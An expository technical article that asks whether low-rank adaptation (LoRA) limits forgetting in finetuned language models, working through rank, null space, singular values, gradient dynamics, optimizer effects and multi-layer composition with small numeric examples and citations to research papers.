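# Does low-rank adaptation limit forgetting? Rank, null space and what a LoRA update leaves unchanged

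## What LoRA, forgetting and null space mean

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a method for finetuning a neural network, which means training an already trained model further to improve it at a new task. Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced it in *LoRA* (2021) as a substitute for full finetuning that needs fewer computing resources. Full finetuning changes every weight in the model, while LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to some of them. Many users also expect a LoRA model to keep more of its old abilities, and a common explanation is that the addition does not respond to most of what passes through the network. Judging that explanation requires some linear algebra and a clear idea of what counts as forgetting.

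### The layer and the update

Large language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represent each token as a vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of blocks. Most of the computation inside a block is matrix multiplication. A linear layer takes a vector x and returns y = Wx, where W is a table of trained numbers called the weight matrix. If W has d rows and k columns, the layer turns k numbers into d numbers, and k is called its input width. The input x for a given token is called an activation.

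Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward part, which processes each token separately. Attention has four weight matrices (query, key, value and output). The feedforward part has two in older designs and three in Llama, Meta's family of open models. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, usually just query and value. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) reports that best practice has since moved to adapting all seven matrices.

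For each chosen matrix, LoRA replaces W by

W + ΔW, where ΔW = γBA.

Here A has r rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and γ is a fixed number. Training changes A and B and leaves W frozen. A compresses the k numbers in x to r numbers, and B spreads those r numbers over the d outputs. The user picks r, typically somewhere between 8 and 64. (Some papers, Biderman and colleagues' among them, swap the letters A and B. The method is the same.)

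A 4096 × 4096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 16, A and B hold 65,536 each, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the total. This saves memory because the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, stores extra values for every number it trains. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. With r = 4 on the query and value matrices, the file they stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

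Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so the model starts out identical to the old one. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the gradients, up to sign conventions, as γGAᵀ for B and γBᵀG for A, where G is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the full matrix. While B is zero, the gradient for A is also zero, so the first gradient step changes only B. The update therefore begins by responding to the random input directions in A. Later steps change A as well.

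The scale γ is normally α/r, where α is a constant that the user sets. Dividing by r is meant to keep the update from growing just because the rank does, which saves some retuning. He and colleagues cite advice to set α = 2r, which cancels the division and leaves γ at 2 for every rank. Hugging Face's *LoRA* describes both α/r and α/√r as options in PEFT, a widely used finetuning library. An experiment that compares ranks may therefore also be comparing scales.

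After training, one can merge the update into the model by adding γBA to W once and storing the sum. The merged model runs exactly as fast as the original, and subtracting γBA recovers W. The difference between the merged matrix and W has low rank, but the merged matrix itself need not.

### Rank, row space and null space

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows. The update ΔW reduces its input to r numbers and computes its output from only those numbers, so its rank is at most r.

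For example, in three dimensions with r = 1 and γ = 1, suppose A is the row (3, 4, 0) and B is the column (1, 2, 2). Then ΔW has the rows (3, 4, 0), (6, 8, 0) and (6, 8, 0). All three are multiples of (3, 4, 0), so the rank is 1.

The row space is the set of all combinations of the rows, here the line through (3, 4, 0). The null space is the set of all inputs x for which ΔWx = 0, here the plane 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 0. The input (4, −3, 7) lies in this plane, so the layer's output for it is the same as before finetuning.

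Row space and null space are perpendicular, and their dimensions add up to the input width (1 + 2 = 3 here; a rank-16 update at width 4096 has a null space of 4080 dimensions). Every input is the sum of a part in the row space and a part in the null space. For example, (1, 0, 0) is (0.36, 0.48, 0) plus (0.64, −0.48, 0). ΔW maps the null-space part to zero and the row-space part to (3, 6, 6), which has length 9. So the update can change the output a lot even when a large part of the input is in the null space.

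Rank counts directions but carries no information about strength. The singular value decomposition covers both. It writes any matrix as a sum with one term per unit of rank:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

The v's are perpendicular input directions of length 1, the u's are perpendicular output directions of length 1, and the σ's, called singular values, are positive numbers in descending order. An input along vᵢ comes out along uᵢ, multiplied by σᵢ. The example above has a single term, with v₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), u₁ = (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and σ₁ = 15.

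The largest singular value of a matrix is its spectral norm, the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any input. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) stretches a circle into an ellipse. The matrix has singular values 3 and 1, so its spectral norm is 3. The Frobenius norm measures the total size of the matrix. It is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, about 3.16 here.

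A low-rank matrix can have a large norm. The matrix with rows (10, 0) and (0, 0) has rank 1 and spectral norm 10. The matrix with rows (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) has rank 2 and spectral norm 0.1. If each were added to a weight matrix, the rank-1 update would leave the outputs for vertical inputs unchanged, but it would change the outputs for horizontal inputs a hundred times as much as the rank-2 update would.

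### What counts as forgetting

Forgetting is the loss of performance or behaviour that the model had before finetuning, measured on anything other than the new task. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. Forgetting also happens under LoRA, and the literature review in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) lists several methods for reducing it. Removing an unmerged adapter (the trained pair A and B) restores the original model, so forgetting under LoRA refers to the model with the adapter in place.

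The most common measure of forgetting is accuracy on benchmarks unrelated to the new task. Biderman and colleagues, who finetuned on code and mathematics, averaged scores on HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a described event), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and ARC-Challenge (grade-school science questions). Such an average can hide forgetting, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. For example, if finetuning makes a model fail 100 questions it used to get right and get right 100 it used to fail, its accuracy on a 1,000-question benchmark stays the same.

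In a single overall score, gains in one subject can offset losses in another, so Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count the items that flip from right to wrong. They also correct for guessing, since two models that guess at random on two-option questions will show 25% "forgetting" even though neither has lost any knowledge. After instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests), they found low to moderate forgetting, with spikes in culture and general knowledge, alongside substantial gains in mathematics.

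Even a genuine flip may not mean that the knowledge is gone. Harmon and colleagues describe models specialised for code that answer a plain factual question and then continue into program code, which makes the answer hard for the grader to extract. Putting worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. Benchmarks also measure only what their questions cover, so three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science are unlikely to show whether a model still refuses dangerous requests.

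Another measure is the loss on text like the pretraining data, meaning how badly the model predicts the next token there. It needs no questions or answer formats, and it covers far more material than a benchmark. But *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) points out that pretraining data for most modern models is partly or wholly proprietary, so outside researchers often have to use public text instead. The loss is also an average over mostly ordinary tokens, so a model could lose a rare fact, or a behaviour that shows up only in certain conversations, with hardly any change in the loss.

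In continual learning, a model learns tasks one after another, and researchers test the earlier tasks again at the end. *An Empirical Analysis of Forgetting in Pre-trained Models with Incremental Low-Rank Updates* (2024) uses a simple LoRA version of this design, training one adapter per task and adding it to the weights before the next task begins. The model's performance right after learning each task provides a clean baseline. The design can miss forgetting of what the model could do before the first task, unless researchers test that separately.

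All of these measures should be reported with the gain on the new task. Biderman and colleagues call it trivial that a model which changes less will forget less. The informative comparison is the learning-forgetting tradeoff, which is how much old performance a model loses for a given gain on the new task.

### Why LoRA might protect old abilities

Hu and colleagues claimed that LoRA saves memory and storage, allows quick switching between tasks and causes no slowdown after merging. They did not claim that it protects old abilities, an expectation that came later. In 2024 Biderman and colleagues cited earlier work for the hypothesis that training fewer parameters keeps a model close to its starting point, and concluded from their own comparison that LoRA "learns less and forgets less", a phrase now common in the field. Hugging Face's *Parameter efficient fine-tuning methods* now lists "less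 forgetting of prior knowledge" as a benefit of such methods, but also advises users to measure retention, because each finetuning step may unlearn something. That caution seems right, since Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA often but not always forgets less than full finetuning, according to the review of earlier work in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025).

If LoRA does protect, there are at least three candidate reasons, and the singular value decomposition puts them in one formula. For an old activation x, the squared size of the output change is

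‖ΔWx‖² = σ₁²(v₁ᵀx)² + … + σᵣ²(vᵣᵀx)².

The change can be small because the sum has few terms, the directions vᵢ are nearly perpendicular to x, or the σᵢ are small.

**Few directions.** If LoRA limits forgetting because a low-rank update can change a weight matrix in only a few input directions, forgetting should rise with the rank r. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues, 2026) shows this mathematically in a simplified setting where a small network learns two tasks in turn. Raising the rank stopped helping with the new task once it matched the number of dimensions that task needed, but forgetting kept growing. In experiments on older language models such as BERT, *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that forgetting dropped sharply once more than about 95% of the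 parameters were frozen, and attributes this to the size of the trainable subspace rather than anything specific to LoRA. This result gives limited support to the rank explanation, because freezing parameters does not restrict a model in the same way as lowering the rank. A weight matrix left fully trainable can still change in every input direction.

Sixteen directions out of 4096 are few, but old activations might lie mostly along those sixteen, or hardly at all. On this account, forgetting depends on that overlap, and some LoRA variants try to control it. MiLoRA initializes A and B from the directions with the smallest singular values in W, on the assumption that these are "less critical for pre-trained knowledge", as *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* puts it. But W alone does not show which inputs the layer receives. CorDA, another variant in Hugging Face's library, runs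 sample data through the model and collects statistics before choosing its directions.

LoRA may forget less simply because its runs end closer to where they began. Rank would then be incidental, and full finetuning that moved the weights equally little might forget equally little. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) studies a toy model of attention in which LoRA is a low-rank perturbation. Its analysis suggests a fairly abrupt switch from remembering to forgetting as the norm of the perturbation grows, and another as the network gets deeper. The size of training steps also matters in practice. The learning-rate schedule proposed in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* reduced forgetting without hurting performance on the new task, whereas simply lowering the learning rate reduced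 forgetting but the model learned the new task less well.

A higher-rank update is not necessarily larger. In one query matrix of GPT-3, Hu and colleagues measured a Frobenius norm of 6.91 for the rank-4 update and 3.57 for the rank-64 update, so the lower-rank update was almost twice as large. To test whether LoRA limits forgetting because its updates have few directions, one would have to vary r while holding the size of ΔW fixed. Testing whether the choice of directions matters would mean comparing updates of equal rank and size that overlap differently with the old activations.

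## Which inputs a low-rank update ignores in one layer

A LoRA update leaves a layer's output for an old activation x unchanged only if ΔWx = 0. The inputs that satisfy this form a space with almost as many dimensions as the input space, but hardly any activations lie exactly in it. Most of the confusion about LoRA and forgetting comes from failing to distinguish the dimension of this space from the number of activations in it.

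### The null space of BA

In ΔWx = γBAx, B acts only on the r numbers in Ax. If these are all zero, ΔWx is zero, so every vector in the null space of A is also in the null space of ΔW.

The converse holds if B has full column rank, meaning that none of its r columns is a linear combination of the others. B then sends only the zero vector to zero, so ΔWx = 0 implies Ax = 0, and ΔW and A have the same null space. If the columns of B are dependent, the update can also ignore inputs that A does not send to zero.

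*Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026) notes that the loss depends on A and B only through their product. Mixing the rows of A and undoing the mixing in B therefore leaves the model unchanged, so the individual rows of A have no meaning apart from the space they span.

The dimensions of the row space and the null space add up to the input width k, a rule called the rank-nullity theorem. The singular value decomposition shows why. Adding k − r further perpendicular directions to v₁, …, vᵣ completes a set of axes for the input space. ΔW sends each added axis to zero, because that axis is perpendicular to all the v's, while any vector with a component along one of the v's gives a nonzero output. The null space therefore has k − r dimensions.

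The row-space part of an activation x is then

x_row = (v₁ᵀx)v₁ + … + (vᵣᵀx)vᵣ.

ΔW maps the null-space part of x to zero, so two activations with the same row-space part get the same output change, however much they differ otherwise. *Controlled Low-Rank Adaptation with Subspace Regularization for Continued Training* (Lu, Qian and colleagues, 2024) starts from this split into row-space and null-space parts and points out that the rank determines the dimension of the null space but not its direction.

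At k = 4096, an update of rank 32 has a null space of 4064 dimensions, or 99.2% of the total. At rank 8 the null space has 4088 dimensions, or 99.8%. So if the size of the null space protected old abilities, rank 32 should protect them almost as well as rank 8. Going from rank 32 to rank 8 is also a fourfold cut in the number of directions the update responds to, which sounds much more important, but neither figure measures how much the outputs change.

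### Ignored directions and ignored inputs

A rank-16 update ignores 99.6% of the directions in a 4096-dimensional input space, but a random activation has probability zero of lying in its null space. To lie there, an activation has to satisfy r equations exactly, one for each row of A. In three dimensions with r = 1, for example, the null space is a plane, and a point chosen at random will almost never lie exactly on it. The same is true at width 4096, even for a rank-1 update.

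A random activation has a small row-space part. The activation's squared length is the sum of its squared components along k perpendicular axes, r of which can be chosen to span the row space. If all directions are equally likely, each axis accounts for 1/k of the squared length on average, so the row space accounts for r/k. For r = 16 and k = 4096, this is 0.39%, with a standard deviation of about 0.14 percentage points. The row-space part is therefore about √(16/4096) = 1/16 as long as the activation.

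The output change also depends on how strongly the update amplifies that small part. Averaging ‖ΔWx‖² over random directions gives

‖x‖² (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)/k = ‖x‖² ‖ΔW‖²/k,

where ‖ΔW‖ on the right is the Frobenius norm. The rank has dropped out of the formula. If a rank-8 update and a rank-4096 update have the same Frobenius norm, they change random inputs by the same amount on average (in squared length). The rank-8 update responds to far fewer directions, but its singular values are larger, and the two effects cancel.

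Lowering the rank reduces the change in the layer's output for a random input if it removes some singular values and leaves the rest the same. Whether training does this is an empirical question. In the GPT-3 query matrix that Hu and colleagues measured, the rank-4 update had almost twice the Frobenius norm of the rank-64 update, so by the formula it would change the output for a random input almost twice as much.

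### Expected output change for real inputs

Activations in a trained model point in some directions more than others. The second-moment matrix C, the average of xxᵀ over a sample of activations, shows which ones.

For a single activation, the squared output change is the sum of the terms σᵢ²(vᵢᵀx)². Since (vᵢᵀx)² = vᵢᵀxxᵀvᵢ, averaging over activations replaces xxᵀ with C and gives

E‖ΔWx‖² = tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) = σ₁² v₁ᵀCv₁ + … + σᵣ² vᵣᵀCvᵣ.

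Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The factor vᵢᵀCvᵢ is the average squared length of the inputs' components along vᵢ. Each term multiplies the strength of the update in one direction by how strongly the old activations lie in that direction.

The sum is zero only if every vᵢ is perpendicular to every old activation in the sample. If the old activations span all k dimensions, every nonzero update changes some old output, even at rank 1. If they span only m dimensions, the other k − m are perpendicular to them, and an update of any rank up to k − m can be confined to those dimensions and leave every old output unchanged. So a rank-1000 update can leave the old outputs unchanged where a rank-1 update changes some of them.

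Unlike the covariance matrix, C is computed without subtracting the mean activation. A component that all activations share adds nothing to the covariance, but it can dominate C. An update that maps this shared component to a nonzero vector changes the layer's output for every input.

A four-dimensional example shows how much an update's effect depends on its direction. Suppose the old activations are (5, 1, 0, 0), (5, 0, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 0, 1), which share a large first coordinate and differ in the others. Take the rank-1 update ΔW = baᵀ, where a has length 1 and b is a fixed output vector. The update shifts the output for x by (aᵀx)b.

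| Direction a | Shift for (5, 1, 0, 0) | Shift for (5, 0, 1, 0) | Shift for (5, 0, 0, 1) | Average squared shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 5b | 5b | 5b | 25‖b‖² |
| (0, 1, −1, 0)/√2 | 0.71b | −0.71b | 0 | 0.33‖b‖² |
| (1, −5, −5, −5)/√76 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three updates have rank 1, norm ‖b‖ and a three-dimensional null space. If a were a direction chosen at random, the average squared shift would be 6.5‖b‖². With a = (1, 0, 0, 0), the update ignores three of the four input dimensions, but 96% of each activation's squared length (25 out of 26) lies in the fourth.

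The size of a shift also does not reliably indicate how much damage it does. With a = (1, 0, 0, 0), all three outputs move by the same 5b, so the differences between them stay the same, and anything later in the network that depends only on those differences is unaffected. With a = (0, 1, −1, 0)/√2, the shifts are much smaller, but the first two outputs move in opposite directions, which changes the difference between them.

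An update must also change outputs on the new task, and linearity limits how much it can do this without changing old outputs. If a new activation is a linear combination of old ones, an update that leaves the old outputs unchanged must leave the new one unchanged too. For example, (5, 1, 1, −1) is the first old activation plus the second minus the third, so no update can change its output without changing at least one of the three old outputs. But (0, 1, 1, 1) is not a combination of the old activations, and an update that uses the harmless direction in the last row of the table can substantially change its output.

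*SeqLoRA* (2026), which studies teaching an image generator one concept after another, derives a related formula for a single linear layer. Forgetting again depends on overlap with old inputs. When the adapters for later concepts are orthogonal to the directions the model learned for an earlier concept, forgetting of that concept comes only from the part of its input covariance outside those directions.

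A small number of directions is also enough for severe damage. Write the original weight matrix as W = s₁p₁q₁ᵀ + s₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …, with the singular values s in descending order. The update

ΔW = −(s₁p₁q₁ᵀ + … + sᵣpᵣqᵣᵀ)

has rank r and cancels the r strongest terms. The finetuned layer then returns zero for every input along q₁ to qᵣ. Lu and colleagues give this as an extreme case and expect it to destroy most of the base model's ability, because the cancelled terms are the best rank-r approximation to W. That seems plausible, although by the formula above the damage depends on how much of the activations lies along the q's. Ordinary training has no reason to produce exactly this update. Still, it has a null space of k − r dimensions like any other update of rank r, so the size of the null space cannot rule it out. In models that Lu and colleagues did train, lowering the rank from 32 to 8 did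 not reduce the measured output change.

### How training sets the row space

The row space depends on the gradients. Let z be the layer's input activation for one training token, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output for that token. The gradient for the full weight matrix is then gzᵀ (Hao, Cao and Mou, 2024, *FLORA*). Over a batch, the gradient G is a sum of such products, so each row of G is a combination of training activations.

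The gradient for A is γBᵀG, and its rows are combinations of training activations too. After T steps of plain gradient descent with learning rate η,

A_T = A₀ − ηγ(B₀ᵀG₀ + … + B_{T−1}ᵀG_{T−1}).

Each row of the trained A is its random starting row plus a combination of training activations. Training B changes how the layer uses the r numbers A outputs, but it cannot make the update respond to an input direction that A maps to zero.

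Hao and colleagues prove that for small learning rates, the trained A is mostly its random starting value, A₀. B begins at zero, so A's gradient is small at first, and changes in A contribute to the update only at second order in the learning rate. To a good approximation, ΔW = γBA₀, and training amounts to full finetuning with each gradient G replaced by a multiple of GA₀ᵀA₀. Multiplying by A₀ᵀA₀ compresses each row of G to r numbers and then expands it to its original length. In a small image classifier with a 768 × 768 layer and r = 8, they found that training B alone performed close to ordinary LoRA, as the approximation predicts.

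Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, found the same pattern when they finetuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, on four language-understanding tasks. The trained A matrices were similar when runs began from the same random A, even if the tasks differed, and dissimilar when runs began from different random A matrices, even if the task was the same. The B matrices showed the reverse pattern and were similar when the task was the same.

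So the directions that a LoRA update ignores may depend more on the random seed than on the training data. Two runs on identical data could do equally well on the new task but disturb different old inputs. It is unclear how far this holds for longer runs and larger models, since A does change in practice. *LoRA-FA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that in Llama-3-8B, A matrices whose entries started out uniformly distributed tended towards a bell-shaped distribution during training.

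Full finetuning by plain gradient descent also ignores some input directions. Its update is ΔW = −η(G₀ + … + G_{T−1}). Every row of this update is a combination of training activations, and no part of it is randomly initialized. The layer therefore gives exactly the same output as before for any activation perpendicular to all the training activations, even though every entry of W was free to change. For example, a single pass over 500 tokens gives an update of rank at most 500, so at width 4096 it ignores at least 3596 dimensions.

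Most finetuning sets have far more than 4096 tokens, so their activations may well span the whole 4096-dimensional input space, leaving a full finetuning update with no exact null space. The update still responds only weakly to directions where the training activations are small, unless the corresponding gradients are unusually large. A LoRA update can respond to at most r independent input directions, whereas in full finetuning the data determine how strongly the update responds to each direction.

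Because A starts at random values, LoRA can change the layer's output for an old input that full finetuning would ignore. Suppose a training activation z is perpendicular to an old activation x. The full-finetuning update is proportional to gzᵀ and ignores x, because zᵀx = 0. While A is still at its random start A₀, the LoRA update is proportional to g(A₀z)ᵀA₀, so its response to x depends on the dot product of A₀z and A₀x. A₀ compresses each vector to r numbers, and vectors that are perpendicular in 4096 dimensions generally do not stay perpendicular when compressed to 16.

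For a random A₀, the response to x is typically about 1/√r of the response to z, with a random sign. That is 35% at r = 8, 25% at r = 16 and 12.5% at r = 64, so a lower rank interferes more with unrelated inputs for the same effect on the training example. The interference arises because most of the row A₀ᵀA₀z is orthogonal to z, and other activations can overlap with that orthogonal part. At r = 16 and k = 4096, the LoRA update needs about 16 times the Frobenius norm of the full-finetuning update to have the same effect on z.

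This calculation is idealised. Old activations usually overlap partly with training activations, so full finetuning disturbs them too, and training on many examples changes A. It still shows that restricting the rank does not automatically reduce interference. Hao and colleagues prove that A₀ᵀA₀, suitably scaled, approaches the identity matrix as r grows, so at high rank the approximate LoRA update approaches the full-finetuning one. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) argues that the result of learning likewise depends on whether A₀ᵀA₀ preserves the important update directions.

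### Freezing A

If A barely changes during training, there is little reason to train it. LoRA-FA, the method of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, freezes A at its random starting values and trains only B in order to save memory. To compute B's gradient, the training program has to store only the r numbers in Ax for each token, whereas ordinary LoRA stores all k numbers in x.

Freezing A at its initial value A₀ also fixes its row space before training. If an activation x satisfies A₀x = 0, this layer's output for x stays the same throughout training, however B changes. Anyone who knows A₀ can identify these inputs in advance. But if A₀ is random, there is no reason to expect them to be the important ones.

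The argument in *LoRA-FA* that freezing A does little harm is weaker than it looks. It relies on approximating a trained update BA by B′A₀, where A₀ is the frozen matrix and B′ is some other matrix. The approximation is exact if the trained A spans the same space as A₀. If the trained A is unrelated to A₀, the paper's appendix gives an expected squared error in A of r(k − r), out of a total squared size of rk. At r = 16 and k = 4096, the error is 99.6% of that total. *LoRA-FA* says that the error per dimension is small when r is much smaller than k, but the error as a share of the total is then close to 100%.

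Zhu and colleagues give a better reason why a random A can be enough. They show that, in a linear model, finding the best B for a fixed A is a regression that predicts the required output change from the r numbers in Ax. If the new task's activations span at most r dimensions, these numbers almost always determine the activation. So for any adapter, some B paired with the random A gives exactly the same outputs on the new task.

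Adapters that are equivalent on the new task can still treat old inputs very differently. Return to the four-dimensional example, and suppose the new task requires the output for n = (0, 1, 1, 1) to change by a vector c. At least three rank-1 updates do this exactly:

- c(0, 1, 1, 1)/3, the update that plain full finetuning on n would find. It shifts each of the three old outputs by c/3.
- c(1, 1, 1, 1)/3, which a frozen A with the row (1, 1, 1, 1) would give. It shifts each old output by 2c.
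- −c(1, −5, −5, −5)/15, which shifts none of them.

All three have the same training loss on n, so the loss doesn't favor the harmless one. Which one gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts and which parameters it can change.

Experiments differ on how much freezing A reduces performance on new tasks. On six language-understanding tasks with RoBERTa-base at rank 8, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report an average of 87.5 for LoRA-FA, 81.9 for LoRA and 87.3 for full finetuning. On grade-school mathematics with Llama-2-7B at rank 64, the respective scores were 57.0, 42.9 and 59.5. But their method also rescales B's gradient so that each step matches the full gradient as closely as the frozen A allows, and this rescaling may explain the gain over ordinary LoRA.

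Zhang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-LoRA*, got the opposite result. With T5-Base at rank 8, LoRA-FA averaged 80.97 on five language-understanding tasks, compared with 85.24 for LoRA. On five harder tasks, LoRA-FA averaged 70.81 and LoRA 77.81. They used the same learning rate for every method within a task, which may not suit LoRA-FA because it trains only B. They attribute LoRA-FA's lower scores to its fixed row space, since training B can only change how the layer responds to the part of an input that lies in that space.

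The paper's own method, CARE-LoRA, keeps A trainable while storing almost as little as LoRA-FA. During the forward pass it fits a small matrix that approximately reconstructs x from Ax, then uses the reconstruction to compute A's gradient. This gradient is the current A multiplied by the (unnormalised) second-moment matrix of the training batch, with the resulting rows then mixed together. Training activations can therefore add new input directions to A, and its row space changes unless the second-moment matrix maps that space onto itself. CARE-LoRA scored 85.22 and 78.18 on the two sets of tasks, about the same as LoRA. This suggests that LoRA-FA did worse in these experiments because of its random row space.

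All these scores measure performance on the new tasks. Aligning the update's row space with the training activations should help with learning, but the update leaves the layer's outputs for old inputs unchanged only if those inputs are orthogonal to that row space.

### Weight decay and Adam

The results so far about which inputs gradient descent ignores assume plain gradient steps. Most language-model finetuning instead uses AdamW, which rescales the gradient separately for each entry of a matrix and applies weight decay, shrinking every trained weight slightly at each step.

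In theory, weight decay on A should remove its random initialization. Each row of A is the sum of a part inside the span of the training activations and a part perpendicular to that span. The perpendicular part gives zero for every training activation, so it doesn't affect the training loss. It does increase the penalty on the squared size of A, so the best solution has no perpendicular part. The update then ignores every input perpendicular to the training activations, as it does in full finetuning with plain gradient descent.

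Xu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *A Margin Perspective on LoRA*, work this out fully for a linear classifier. They assume that the finetuning inputs are perpendicular to one another and to all pretraining inputs, and that the rank is at least the number of finetuning classes. The optimal update then lies in the span of the finetuning inputs, so ΔWx = 0 for every pretraining input x. They offer this to explain why LoRA resists forgetting.

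The result is correct under its assumptions, but low rank contributes little to it. The argument with the perpendicular part applies equally to a full-rank update with a penalty on its size. The old inputs are protected because they are assumed to be perpendicular to the new ones, which Xu and colleagues call "arguably a strong assumption in practice". Inputs that share a large component, like the three in the example above, cannot satisfy it.

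They also define forgetting in an unusual way. They measure the margin, the smallest gap between the correct class's score and its nearest competitor's, and divide it by the norm of the whole weight matrix. If the update and the original weights have equal norms, this normalised margin falls by 29% on the pretraining data, even though every score there is unchanged.

Training runs may also end long before weight decay has removed A's random initial values, A₀. In AdamW, each step's decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting. With η = 0.0002, λ = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, decay alone removes about 2% of A₀. Xu and colleagues treat AdamW's decay as analogous to their penalty, but with settings like these the trained A would still be far from the optimum they describe.

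Under full finetuning, weight decay acts on W itself, so ΔW includes a small negative multiple of W. This slightly shrinks the layer's output for every input, including those perpendicular to all the training data, so those inputs are no longer in the null space of ΔW. With the same settings, the shrinkage would be about 2%. LoRA freezes W, so decay acts only on A and B and pulls the update towards zero. This advantage of LoRA comes from freezing W and would be just as large at high rank.

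Adam (AdamW without the weight decay) also changes the update's null space, but it does so by scaling each entry of the gradient separately. It divides each entry by a running estimate of that entry's typical size, which on the first step leaves little more than the entry's sign. Suppose the only training activation is (5, 1, 0, 0). Plain gradient descent changes each row of W by a multiple of (5, 1, 0, 0), so the update has no effect on the layer's output for the perpendicular input (1, −5, 0, 0). Adam's first step changes each row by a multiple of (1, 1, 0, 0), whose dot product with (1, −5, 0, 0) is −4, so the output for that input changes.

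Under Adam, the rows of A in ordinary LoRA can also leave the space spanned by their random starting values and the training activations. The trained update still ignores k − r dimensions, but we can no longer tell from the training data which inputs it is certain to ignore. Momentum does not cause this problem, because it averages past gradients, and an average of combinations of training activations is another such combination. With A frozen, the guarantee for inputs with A₀x = 0 holds under any optimizer, since no step changes A.

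A method that trains A must therefore correct it during training if A is to ignore chosen inputs. *SPACE-LoRA* (2026) projects A away from a protected subspace after each optimizer step, so the low-rank update's output is exactly zero for inputs in that subspace, whatever the value of B. This guarantee covers one layer and the inputs that layer receives. If finetuning has changed an earlier layer, the same text may produce a different input to this layer, and part of that input may lie outside the protected subspace.

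## Why low rank in each layer does not bound the change in the whole model

LoRA usually adapts many layers, so after finetuning most layers receive inputs that have been changed by the updates to earlier layers. Knowing the null space of each update is therefore not enough to predict how the model's output will change.

### How two harmless updates combine

Take two linear layers in sequence, with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and updates ΔW₁ and ΔW₂. The change in the whole map is

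(W₂ + ΔW₂)(W₁ + ΔW₁) − W₂W₁ = W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂W₁ + ΔW₂ΔW₁.

The term ΔW₂ΔW₁ appears only when both layers change, and it can be large even when the other two terms contribute nothing. Suppose the input is (1, 0), W₁ is the identity, and W₂ keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero. Both updates have rank 1: ΔW₁ adds the first coordinate to the second, and ΔW₂ adds ten times the second coordinate to the first.

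| Updates in place | Input to layer 2 | Output of layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| ΔW₁ only | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| ΔW₂ only | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (11, 0) |

The original activation (1, 0) lies in the null space of ΔW₂, but ΔW₁ moves it out.

In a purely linear network, the ranks of the updates limit the rank of the total change. The last two terms of the formula combine to ΔW₂(W₁ + ΔW₁), which has rank at most r, so the whole change has rank at most 2r. For L layers the limit is Lr. This limit is weak in a deep network, since 256 layers with rank-16 updates are enough to allow a full-rank change at width 4096.

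Nonlinear functions between the layers remove even this limit. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a rank-1 update adds (1, 1, 1) to a layer's output for three inputs, whose original outputs were (1, −5, −5), (−5, 1, −5) and (−5, −5, 1). After ReLU, the three changes are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so an update that changes this layer's output along one direction changes the next layer's input along three.

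### How much rank is enough to imitate another network

In *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zeng and Lee (2023) calculate how closely a linear network of L square layers can match a target matrix when each layer gets an update of rank at most R. Let E be the target minus the product of the frozen weight matrices. The smallest achievable error, in spectral norm, is the (RL + 1)th largest singular value of E, so the match is exact once RL reaches the rank of E. This result requires the frozen matrices, and certain sums of their product with low-rank matrices, to be invertible, which holds with probability 1 if the weights are random.

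The main theorem in "The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation" covers fully connected ReLU networks. Suppose the frozen network and the target both have width D, and the frozen network has M layers for every layer of the target. For randomly drawn weights, updates of rank D/M in each layer are then enough to reproduce the target exactly on any bounded set of inputs. For example, rank-32 updates can make a 64-layer network of width 1024 reproduce a typical two-layer network of the same width. The target doesn't have to resemble the frozen network, so these updates can completely replace the function the frozen network computed.

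The proof requires trainable biases, which are constants added to each layer's output. Large biases keep the inputs to most of the ReLUs positive. Each group of M layers then acts as a single linear map up to its last ReLU, so the result for linear networks applies.

The theorem is weaker for transformers. If the frozen model and the target have the same size, LoRA can make the frozen model match the target with a rank of half the embedding size (the length of the vectors passed between blocks). For an embedding size of 4096, that means rank 2048, far above what people use. Zeng and Lee also leave out skip connections, which add a block's input to its output in real transformers.

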